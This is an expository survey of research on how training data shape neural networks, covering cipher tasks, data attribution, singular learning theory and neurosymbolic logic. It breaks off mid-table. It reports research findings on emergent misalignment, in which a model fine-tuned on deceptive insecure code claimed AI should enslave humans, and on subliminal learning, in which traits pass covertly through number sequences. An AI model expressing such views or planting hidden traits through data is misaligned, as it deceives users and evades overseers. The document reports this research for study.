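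They predicted that language models would do better on tasks that appear often in text, even when a rarer task is no harder. They also predicted better performance when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if probability should be irrelevant. Their argument for the second prediction uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

When someone decodes a cipher, only one message fits the input. The first factor, how well a message fits, should therefore be zero for every other message, and the second, how likely the message is to occur in English, should make no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give several messages some chance of fitting. Suppose it rates the fit of the correct but strange message at 0.9 and of a wrong but ordinary one at 0.1. If the ordinary message is 100 times as likely to occur in English, multiplying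 the factors gives it a score of 10 against 0.9, so the model should choose the wrong message. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if they came from this calculation, not that models carry it out.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and explanations of the cipher often use a shift of 1. These are the three most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences at every possible shift, told it which shift to use and gave it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13, but only 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with any other shift. Some of its mistakes were fluent sentences,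 as when it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Accuracy also depended on the probability of the answer. With a shift of 13, it fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on sentences that the researchers had made improbable by substituting unlikely words and shuffling the result.

A comparison of sorting tasks suggests that difficulty alone does not explain why GPT-4 does worse on rare tasks. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in C4 as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. Mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted 82% and 80% of number lists correctly, so sorting backwards is not always harder for the model. It remains unexplained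 why GPT-4 did better on shift ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents from C4.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same kinds of effect.

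OpenAI's o1 was a good test of the idea because OpenAI had trained it to reason step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that an early version, o1-preview, was much better than its predecessors but still decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and only 47% of the least probable. The gap between common and rare tasks seemed to disappear, but partly because the tasks had become too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using lists in which every word began with "i", o1-preview again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It formed acronyms from the first or second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more reasoning tokens for second letters, which people rarely use to make acronyms.

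The theory predicts which of two tasks will be harder, not what a model will answer, so a model that gets everything right can't refute it. The theory will therefore be harder to test as models improve, although token counts can still reveal differences in difficulty. The figures for o1-preview are also two years old and may not apply to stronger models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that writes better instructions for a model, partly by explaining what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. The method helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, but several of the models tested were from 2024 or early 2025.

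### Same data, different steps

Training data can determine every output of a network without determining the steps that compute it. For example, the four rows of the truth table for OR cover every possible input. The one-step and two-step OR networks described earlier both fit these rows perfectly, so the data don't favor either one. The architecture might favor one, because a single neuron can't carry out the two steps, and the starting weights might too.

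The 100 BERT models suggest that this happens in practice too. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that did relatively well on the misleading sentences used syntactic features, while the others used something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order. Later work by Juneja and colleagues found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Researchers can move between the weights of two models in the same group while the loss stays low, but the loss rises on the way from one group to the other.

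This is evidence that training led to different internal strategies, but the two groups also gave different outputs on some inputs. It is harder to show that two large networks agree on every input but use different steps, because nobody can test every input. There is also some evidence on the other side, since networks trained separately often develop similar representations, as Simon and colleagues pointed out. Mathematical theories of how data shape a network's structure are meant to explain such similarities.

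### When the content of the data is a poor guide

Someone who reads a training set may also misjudge what a network will learn from it. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, claiming, for example, that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

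Two controls narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code was not enough to produce it. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not have the effect either when the user had asked for the code for a computer security class, so the flaws in the code were not enough. The effect apparently depended on the assistant deceiving someone. A careful reader could have noticed the deception in the data, but few people would have predicted such broad consequences.

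In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the training process, the original model and the data. They varied the learning schedule but found no strong examples of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. Such a model may still exist, but ordinary training does not seem to produce one easily. The original model's activations on the test questions could predict how aligned the answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changed the activations for training prompts and test questions in similar ways. The fine-tuning data evidently acted on an internal organisation that the model already had, which may be why the result is so hard to predict from those data alone.

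Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported a stranger effect than emergent misalignment, where the data at least contained something objectionable. In this effect, called subliminal learning, they gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as an obsession with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on sequences like "845, 778, 982" that never mentioned the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes acquired the trait and might answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

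In one experiment, a student model named owls as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured owls, and over 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without this preference did not produce the increase. The student also did not acquire the preference when the researchers put the numbers in its prompt instead of training it on them, which suggests that the numbers contain no message that a model can pick up just by reading them.

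The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A small example shows why shared starting weights could matter. Suppose a teacher and a student both start with two weights equal to 1, and each outputs the sum of its inputs times their weights. The teacher then acquires a trait, which is a stronger response to the second input, so its weights become 1 and 2. The student trains only on the input (1, 1), for which the teacher outputs 3 and the student 2. The slope of the squared error is −2 for each weight, and a step of a tenth of its size raises both weights to 1.2. The student's response to the second input alone has now risen from 1 to 1.2, closer to the teacher's 2, although the student never saw that input alone. (Its response to the first input has also risen, which takes it further from the teacher, so the copying is imprecise.)

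In a large network, a weight that affects number sequences may also affect what the model says about cats. If a student model starts with the same weights as its teacher, training it to match the teacher's numbers tends to bring it closer to the teacher in other respects too. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single, very small training step. A student that starts with different weights may produce its numbers using weights that have nothing to do with cats. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on images of random noise to match a teacher's extra outputs, which did not stand for digits. The students learned to recognise handwritten digits, but only if they had started with the same weights as the teacher.

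*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Its experiments use models with public weights, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the GPT models in which the effect appeared most reliably. If this explanation is right, subliminal learning in language models is narrower than it first seemed. The explanation would not obviously cover the digit experiment, which used ordinary training on small networks.

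Training on the same number sequences can make one network prefer cats and leave another unchanged. A theory that infers what a network has learned from the content of its data would get at least one of these cases wrong unless it also accounted for the network's starting weights and training method.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Researchers can also work backwards from a particular output to the training examples that contributed to it, which is called data attribution. They could test an example's effect by retraining the network without it and comparing the results. Doing this for millions of examples would take far too much computation, so they usually estimate the effect.

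One common estimate, the influence function, asks how far the best weights would move if a single example counted for less. For a network with one weight w, the estimated change from removing one of n examples is

change in w ≈ (slope of that example's loss) / (n × curvature)

where the curvature measures how quickly the slope of the average loss changes as w changes. Suppose three examples have the input 1 and desired outputs of 1, 2 and 6. With squared error, the best weight is their average, 3. The slope of the third example's loss is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6 and the curvature is 2, so the formula predicts that removing this example will change the weight by −6 / (3 × 2) = −1, to 2. Retraining actually gives 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimate has the right direction but the wrong size, because one example in three is too large a share of the data for the approximation. With thousands of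 examples, it would be very accurate for this simple model.

Influence functions are harder to apply to deep networks, whose loss can have many low points and whose training often stops before reaching one. They also use the curvature of the loss, which is a table with a row and a column for each weight. For the small Inception that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used for CIFAR10, the table would have about 2.7 trillion entries. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. Some newer methods compute influence only for the few weights that LoRA adds, and others ignore curvature altogether. Both kinds still have to store and compare large numbers of slopes.

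Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, estimate which training examples influenced a text that a model has generated. They adjust the model's weights slightly to make the text more likely, and then less likely, and measure how much each adjustment changes the model's loss on each training example. They treat large changes as a sign of influence. They report that the method beats earlier ones on standard measures, but still describe the general task as an open problem.

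Better estimates of an example's influence would still leave some difficulties. Removing one of two identical sentences may have no effect because the other remains, and ablating neurons one at a time has the same weakness. Data Shapley, a method based on game theory, reduces this problem by averaging an example's contribution over many subsets of the data, but it requires much more computation. The effect of removing an example may also vary between training runs. If changing the random seed alters an answer more than removing the example does, the example's influence on one trained network may be a poor guide to its influence on the next.

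Attribution also identifies which training examples mattered without explaining what the network learned from them. In the case of subliminal learning, a perfect attribution method would presumably pick out the number sequences, but a person reading them still couldn't tell what the network had learned.

Attribution methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares several families of method and warns that relying on only one may give an incomplete picture of how data influenced a model. It also warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supported their claim, even after others had given negative results.

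## Can the statistics of the data explain what a network has learned?

Data attribution deals with training examples one at a time. Researchers can also start from statistics of the whole training set, such as how often two properties or two words occur together, and try to derive from them what a network will learn. They can do this exactly for a few very simple kinds of network.

### Canaries, salmon, oaks and roses

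Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them, so its output is simply W₂ · W₁ · x. Each input identifies an item, and the network learns to output the item's properties. Here is a slightly extended version of their example:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
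|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites any such table as a sum of simpler ones. Each simpler table has a score for every item, a score for every property and an overall strength, the singular value. This table breaks down into four parts, which differ in the signs of their item scores:

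| Part | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | + | + | + | + | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Bird against fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree against flower | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 |

Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, that learning is slow and that the weights start out small and random. The network then learns each part independently. If s is a part's strength in the data and a is how much of it the network has learned so far, then

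rate of change of a = 2a(s − a) / τ

where τ sets the timescale. Because the two layers multiply each other, small weights in one layer slow down learning in the other. When a is close to 0 it therefore grows in proportion to itself, and it grows faster if s is large. Getting from a small starting value ε to within ε of s takes about (τ/s) × ln(s/ε). With ε at 0.01, the network needs 2.1τ to learn what all four items share, 3.0τ to separate animals from plants, and 4.6τ for each of the finer distinctions. In a network with only one layer of weights, all four parts take between 4.6τ and 5.6τ, so there are no such stages.

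The order of learning has an odd side effect. These are the network's predictions for "flies" as it learns one part after another:

| Learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Also bird against fish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halfway through training, the network gives a salmon a score of 0.5 for flying, although every salmon in its training data had a 0. It has learned that animals differ from plants but not yet how the two animals differ. Children also hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones, and Saxe and colleagues suggest that these beliefs may arise in a similar way.

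The theory also describes the activations between the two layers. The data determine how the items are arranged there up to a rotation, which depends on the starting weights. Two networks trained on this table will both place the canary nearer to the salmon than to the oak, but a neuron that tracks animals in one may track a mixture of distinctions in the other. Even in this simple case, we can interpret the arrangement as a whole from the statistics, but not individual neurons.

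A network without a nonlinear function could never learn a rule like "one or the other but not both". Adding layers changes how such a network learns but not what it can represent. But Saxe and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which a nonlinear network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. Other papers relax some of the theory's assumptions. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends it to networks that use max(0, z). *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) finds that linear networks with random starting weights settle on the right distinctions before the loss falls at all, and only then learn each to its full strength. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* adds that a network with too few neurons between its layers learns only the strongest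 distinctions.

### Months in a circle

Similar mathematics applies to word embeddings, which methods such as word2vec learn entirely from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier proof that these methods pick out the strongest patterns in a table of scores:

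M = (P − Q) / ½(P + Q)

Here P is how often two words occur together and Q is how often they would by chance. The score is 0 if P equals Q, 1 if P is three times Q, and −1 if P is a third of Q.

Suppose each season has a score of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. An embedding method searches for vectors whose dot products match these scores. The vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter match them exactly and lie on a circle in the order of the seasons.

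Karkada and colleagues found that in English Wikipedia the score for two months depends almost entirely on the time between them. They proved that whenever the score depends only on this kind of separation, the embeddings consist of sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves puts the months in a circle, and the faster ones add ripples. Historical years have a first and a last, so they form an open curve. Embeddings of American states vary gradually across the map. The same shapes appear in the internal representations of large language models.

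The theory also explains why a simple probe can read latitude and longitude from a model's activations, as in the Pythia experiment described earlier. It is enough that texts tend to mention nearby places together.

Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, and the months still formed a circle. Words like "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the time of year, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, though the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough. Someone tracing the circle back to particular sentences would probably look first at those that mention two months, but none of those is necessary.

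Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, generalise the proof to other symmetries and use it to explain why language models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis from word pairs to next-token prediction, and likewise treats concepts as the main components of the data's statistics. Karkada and colleagues noted that their theory did not explain hierarchies of concepts, but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that co-occurrence explains them too.

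The proofs cover word embeddings, which are the same in every sentence, whereas a language model's representation of a word changes with context. When a prompt makes it clear that "May" is a month, the months form a better circle in later layers than in earlier ones, and Karkada and colleagues have no theory of this. The existence of a circle also does not show that a model uses it to work out which month comes five months after November, a question they leave to a separate but closely related research programme.

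### Many weights, one function

These theories work because the models are simple enough to solve. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, applies to deep networks as well, but it describes the shape of the loss around a solution, not the solution itself.

The theory starts from the fact that many settings of the weights compute the same function. If a neuron applies max(0, z), doubling its incoming weights and its constant and halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's output. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all 0, its incoming weights can take any value. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, point out that the size of a single weight may therefore reveal nothing about what a network does. It makes more sense to study the set of settings that work about equally well.

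The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly this set shrinks as the permitted loss falls. Each time the permitted loss is halved, the volume of the set falls by a factor of about 2 to the power λ. Some small examples show how this works, with the loss measured from its lowest value:

| Loss | Settings with a loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | an interval of width proportional to √ε | 1/2 |
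| w⁴ | an interval of width proportional to the fourth root of ε | 1/4 |
| u² + v² | a disc of area proportional to ε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | a strip of width proportional to √ε | 1/2 |

In the last row, u and v can change by any amount provided the changes cancel out, so the two weights count as one. A low coefficient means the region is flat or has directions in which nothing changes.

Flat regions have an advantage in Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It gives every setting some probability in advance, and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts the data. The result is the posterior distribution. After n examples, the probability of a region with loss L and coefficient λ is roughly proportional to

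exp(−nL) × n^(−λ)

Suppose two regions have the same loss but coefficients of 10 and 12. After 1,000 examples, the first is about 1,000², or a million, times as probable as the second, because it contains far more settings that fit the data well, not because any single setting fits better.

A flat region can be more probable than a sharper one even if it fits the data worse. If its loss is 0.01 higher per example, it is still more probable after 1,000 examples but not after 2,000. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn in *You Are What You Eat* that training might therefore produce a simple solution with unwanted behaviour instead of a more complex one that does what the developers intended. Developers try to make AI systems behave as intended mainly by choosing the training data, they argue, and the data often leave several solutions open. The paper concludes that aligning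 AI requires a science of how data shape a network's structure and how structure shapes its behaviour in new situations. It answers objections that such a science may be unnecessary or out of reach by arguing that a shallow, empirical understanding is unlikely to be safe enough, however hard the alternative.

### What is proved for programs

The learning coefficient is a single number, but the shape of the loss might contain much more information about how a network works. Murfet and Troiani (2026) proved in *Programs as Singularities* that it does for one kind of program.

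Their programs are Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other by reading its rules from another tape. Murfet and Troiani suppose that the universal machine may misread a rule each time it consults one. The probabilities of misreading can vary continuously, as a network's weights do, so every combination of them has a loss. A program that always gives the right answer minimises this loss.

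For each entry i in the rules, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which misreading that entry once would make the program give the wrong answer on input x. Murfet and Troiani replace the loss with a polynomial that has the same geometry, and prove that its curvature in the directions of entries i and j is given by

½ × curvature = average over inputs of gᵢ(x) × gⱼ(x)

If the program never reads an entry, g is 0 and the loss is flat in that direction. If the program handles different inputs by separate routes, two entries that matter only on different routes have g values whose product is always 0, so the table of curvatures splits into blocks that match the routes. If the program corrects its own errors, a single misreading does not change the output and the loss is flatter still. Two programs that compute the same function by different steps can therefore have different geometries, and a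 Bayesian learner can favour one over the other.

The formula is a theorem for programs that answer yes or no on a finite set of inputs within a fixed number of steps. Murfet and Troiani also claim that the geometry reflects the structure of programs in general. There is no general definition of a program's internal structure to compare the geometry with, so they can't prove this claim and support it with examples instead.

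The corresponding idea for neural networks is a hypothesis that Murfet and Troiani call structural Bayesianism. It holds that a network's internal structure is encoded in the local posterior, which is the posterior restricted to settings near the trained weights. On this view, the algorithm a network has learned affects which changes to the weights are harmless, which raise the loss and which compensate for each other.

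Adam and colleagues provide some evidence that the statistics of the data can explain what a network has learned. They made many small random changes to a network's weights, mostly ones that kept the loss low, and recorded how the loss on each input changed. If the losses on two inputs rise and fall together, the network probably handles both with the same weights. In a small transformer trained on two kinds of modular arithmetic, addition and division problems formed separate clusters. In an Inception network trained on ImageNet, the clusters matched a standard hierarchy of concepts that had not been given to the network. The clusters separated only animals from things early in training, then groups such as dogs, and finally narrower categories. Saxe and colleagues derived the same order for linear networks.

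### Running the calculation backwards

If the local posterior encodes structure, one can ask how that structure would respond to different data. Physicists call a system's response to a small outside influence a susceptibility, such as the change in a material's magnetisation when a magnetic field is applied. In a network, the influence is a slight shift in the training data, and the response is the change in an average over the local posterior.

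Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, explain how to calculate this for an attention head. They hold all the other weights fixed, sample settings of the head's weights near the trained ones, and record how much each setting raises the overall loss. They also record its loss on one training example. The head's susceptibility to that example is

χ = −covariance(rise in overall loss, loss on the example − overall loss)

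taken over the samples. It estimates how the average rise would change if the example became slightly more common, without any retraining.

Doing this for many heads and examples produces a table of how changes in the data affect structure. Patterning reverses the calculation to find data that would produce a wanted structure. Suppose adding a unit of data A raises one structural measure by 2 and another by 1, while adding a unit of data B raises only the second, by 1. To raise the first measure by 1 without changing the second, one would add half a unit of A and remove half a unit of B.

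Wang and Murfet first tried this on induction heads, which help a language model repeat earlier text. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", these heads make "cat" more likely to follow. In a transformer with 3 million weights, the second strongest pattern in the table of susceptibilities linked induction heads to repeated phrases in the data. Wang and Murfet then trained four new models for each of four weightings of the relevant tokens. When training ignored those tokens, induction heads hardly formed. When it counted them two or four times, the heads formed sooner. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with the fourfold weighting often had three. These results confirm the prediction, but the test is weak because anyone who knew what induction heads do would have expected fewer of them in a model that isn't trained to predict repetitions.

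In the second experiment, which is harder to explain away, small transformers learned to judge whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Wang and Murfet calculated which training examples would raise one solution's learning coefficient more than the other's, and added more of those. Both rules reject all the added sequences, so the additions did not reveal which rule was correct. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on the kind of sequences left out of training.

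| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more sequences that are almost nested | 0.4% |
| With more sequences that have almost equal counts | 49.7% |

A network that counts gets the omitted sequences wrong, so the first addition made all 100 networks count, and the second made more of them check the nesting. The method had chosen data that changed the algorithm as intended, but one intermediate prediction failed. The second addition should have raised the learning coefficient of counting, but it lowered both coefficients, and lowered that of nesting by more. The planned result therefore occurred for a different reason than predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the calculation holds only for tiny changes in the data and that theirs were too large.

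Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, tested a prediction of the same kind. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. Some grids were sparse and others dense. They calculated susceptibilities for the cells that had to be filled to complete a path, and these indicated that the network would learn about paths more easily from sparse grids. On retraining, networks did learn faster from mostly sparse grids and more slowly from mostly dense ones. In a second network, which predicted how colliding particles move, a susceptibility changed sign at about the point in training when the network learned to handle collisions.

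### A model with a billion weights

All these networks are small. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether the geometry of a larger model agrees with what interventions reveal about it. They studied Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 versions saved during training, on a task that requires closing four types of brackets.

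They first identified a circuit of 26 components, out of 144, using only interventions. Removing the part of the activations that seemed to track open brackets reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size barely changed it. Separately, they measured how much the model's predictions changed when they slightly altered each component's weights. If geometry reflects mechanism, the predictions should be more sensitive to the weights of components whose removal has a larger effect.

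The two sets of changes agreed to some extent, with a median correlation of 0.51 and a positive correlation for 97% of components. But when Ji and colleagues compared each component's sensitivity with the typical effect of removing components in the model, instead of with the effect of removing that component, the correlation was still 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from a trend across the whole model. A second measure, which counts the directions in which a component's weights are constrained and so is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to each component, but it followed the changes only weakly in the circuit (0.09), where a match would have been most informative. A third measure matched almost perfectly, but it records what happens when a component's output changes slightly, so it is nearly an intervention itself.

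Ji and colleagues also found that sampling at standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. With settings tight enough to prevent this, the results mostly reflected the researchers' choice of where to sample. Earlier estimates for models of this size may therefore measure something other than local geometry. At the end of training, the correlation between geometry and interventions was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets but 0.16 on brackets in natural text, for which nobody had identified the circuit.

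### Is training Bayesian?

Engineers train networks by following the slope of the loss, not by sampling from a posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that training need not produce the most probable weights, and Wang and Murfet call the match between training and posterior sampling a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

The local posterior can describe a network's surroundings however the network got there, so the work on clusters and circuits does not need training to be Bayesian, but predicting which of several solutions training will find requires it to be at least roughly so. The bracket experiment supports this assumption, because the networks changed in the predicted direction, but it also gives reason for caution. With plenty of data, a true Bayesian learner would nearly always choose the solution with the lower coefficient, unless the two were almost equal. Yet on the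 original data, some networks learned to count and others to check nesting, in proportions that depend partly on the starting weights. Saxe and colleagues avoid this difficulty by solving the equations of training itself, though only for linear networks.

### Who names the coordinates?

A structural measure is a number that researchers still have to interpret. Wang and Murfet could link the second pattern in their table to induction only because earlier researchers had found induction heads and others had looked at which tokens scored highest. Even that label simplifies the pattern, which contrasts repeated phrases with word endings in the data, and the induction circuit with everything else in the network. Hitchcock and colleagues had to choose in advance which physical quantities to study.

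Wang and Murfet cite a comparison in which half of the clusters found with susceptibilities in a small language model matched features that sparse autoencoders found in a model five times its size. This agreement suggests that both methods detect something real, but people had to interpret the autoencoder features too.

These methods can't answer some questions about meaning. The neuron from the beginning computes OR if 1 means true and AND if 1 means false. Switching between these readings doesn't change the weights, outputs or loss, so the learning coefficient and every susceptibility stay the same. The geometry of the loss might distinguish the one-step OR network from the two-step one, but it can't determine whether either computes OR.

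## Can logic give a network's states a meaning?

D'Avila Garcez and Odense use logic to supply the interpretation that a network's weights leave open. They argue that AI has become a powerful new language of science but lacks a semantics, so scientists can make a discovery with a network without being able to translate what it learned into knowledge people understand.

### From states to interpretations

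*A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) formally defines a knowledge base as a set of sentences in a logical language. A knowledge base L entails another, L′, if every model of L (every interpretation that makes L true) is also a model of L′.

Connecting a network N to the language takes three ingredients:

- an encoding function, which assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network;
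- the states that the network settles into or keeps returning to;
- a way of combining the interpretations of those states, in practice either union or intersection.

If M(N) is the combined set and M(L) is the set of models of L, then

N is a neural model of L if M(N) is not empty and M(N) ⊆ M(L)

N is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, L entails L′ exactly when M(N) ⊆ M(L′)

Suppose two neurons stand for the sentences A and B, with 1 for true, and each fires when its total input is at least 0. Each has a constant of 2, a weight of −1 on its own last output and a weight of −1.5 on the other neuron's. If both are silent, each has a total of 2, so both fire next. If both fire, each total is 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so both fall silent. If only one fires, both fire next. The network therefore ends up alternating between "both true" and "both false", whatever state it starts in. Together,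 these two states are the models of "A if and only if B", so the network is a semantic encoding of that sentence. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare it to the Necker cube, a drawing that people see alternately in two orientations.

A network that always settled with both neurons firing would be only a neural model of the same sentence. It would never violate "A if and only if B", but it would also make A true, which the sentence doesn't imply.

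### A program that settles

One of their examples is a program with three lines: C if A; C if B; A. The last line states that A is true. The network has one neuron for each letter and a hidden neuron, h. The constant is 1 for A and −1 for the others, and the weights from A to h, from B to h and from h to C are all 1. Suppose A starts true, B and C start false, and h starts silent.

| | A | B | h | C |
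|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one update | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After three updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the first update, h's total is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so it fires. C still receives nothing, and its total is −1. At the second update, C receives 1 from h and fires too. Nothing changes after that. Someone running the program by hand would start with the fact A, apply the rules until nothing new followed, and also end with A and C true.

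Whether this counts as a semantic encoding depends on the logic. In logic programming, anything that doesn't follow from the rules is false. B is therefore false, as it is in the network, so the network encodes the program. In ordinary propositional logic, the three sentences don't settle whether B is true. The same network, with the same reading of its neurons, is then only a neural model, because it makes B false, which the sentences don't require.

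The definition assigns no meaning to h. Odense and d'Avila Garcez treat hidden neurons as aids to computation, and require states that differ only in their hidden neurons to have the same interpretations. They prove that a feed-forward network encodes "the output is true if and only if φ" exactly when it computes φ from its inputs. The one-step and two-step OR networks therefore encode the same sentence, although they use different steps. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know how a network works. Researchers could extend the encoding to hidden neurons, but they would first have to find out what those neurons represent.

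### Training as a search for a model

Giving each atomic sentence its own neuron is impractical for images. A network that takes two handwritten digits and outputs 1 if the first is smaller would need a neuron for every possible pair of pictures. Instead, the pixels identify the pair, and the output gives the truth value of "smaller than" for that pair. Each state fixes the truth value for only one pair, so many interpretations are consistent with it. Only one interpretation, which covers every pair, is consistent with all the states.

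A set of labelled photographs is then a knowledge base of sentences like "photograph 17 shows a cat", and training is a search for one of its models. Logic gives no reason to prefer one model to another. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense acknowledge, learners have to rely on an inductive bias from outside logic, such as the assumption that similar inputs have similar labels.

Background knowledge can narrow the choice of models. Suppose that 20% of training runs on the data alone find the right model and 60% find models that violate a rule we know to be true. If adding the rule eliminated those 60% and kept the other outcomes in the same proportions, the success rate would rise to 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. D'Avila Garcez and Odense would like learning algorithms to work this way, but they warn that an extra rule can change the shape of the loss unpredictably and may even make the right model less likely.

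They distinguish four ways in which a network can come to encode a knowledge base:

- **Strong encoding:** engineers choose the weights so that the network carries out the rules, as in the three-line program. They can prove that the encoding is correct, but further training may erase it.
- **Soft encoding:** engineers add the rules to the loss function, and the network learns to satisfy them approximately. If the rules and the data conflict, it can learn a compromise.
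- **Hard encoding:** the architecture makes every network of a certain design satisfy a rule, whatever its weights. For example, a final layer that selects only the highest-scoring label guarantees that exactly one label is true.
- **Equivalence:** every network in a class encodes some knowledge base of a logic, and some network in the class encodes each knowledge base.

Engineers can also encode "exactly one label is true" as a soft constraint. Suppose a network gives three labels probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and we treat the labels as independent. The probability that exactly one is true is 0.128 + 0.288 + 0.048 = 0.464. A common loss function is the negative logarithm of this probability, here 0.77. The loss falls towards 0 as one label's probability approaches 1 and the others approach 0.

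### What the equivalence results prove

D'Avila Garcez and Odense list three equivalences between networks and logics, but their journal paper proves something weaker in each case.

One case is the Hopfield network, in which any two neurons influence each other with the same weight in both directions. The neurons update one at a time without ever raising a quantity called energy, so the network settles in a state where changing any single neuron would not lower the energy. The matching logic is penalty logic, which assigns each sentence a penalty. An interpretation's penalty is the sum of the penalties of the sentences it makes false, and the models are the interpretations with the lowest penalty. Odense and d'Avila Garcez report a proof by Gadi Pinkas that every Hopfield network has a knowledge base whose penalties rank interpretations in the same order as the network's energies. Every knowledge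 base also has such a network, though the network may need hidden neurons.

A network can get stuck. Suppose "A" has a penalty of 1 and "A if and only if B" has a penalty of 3.

| A | B | Penalty |
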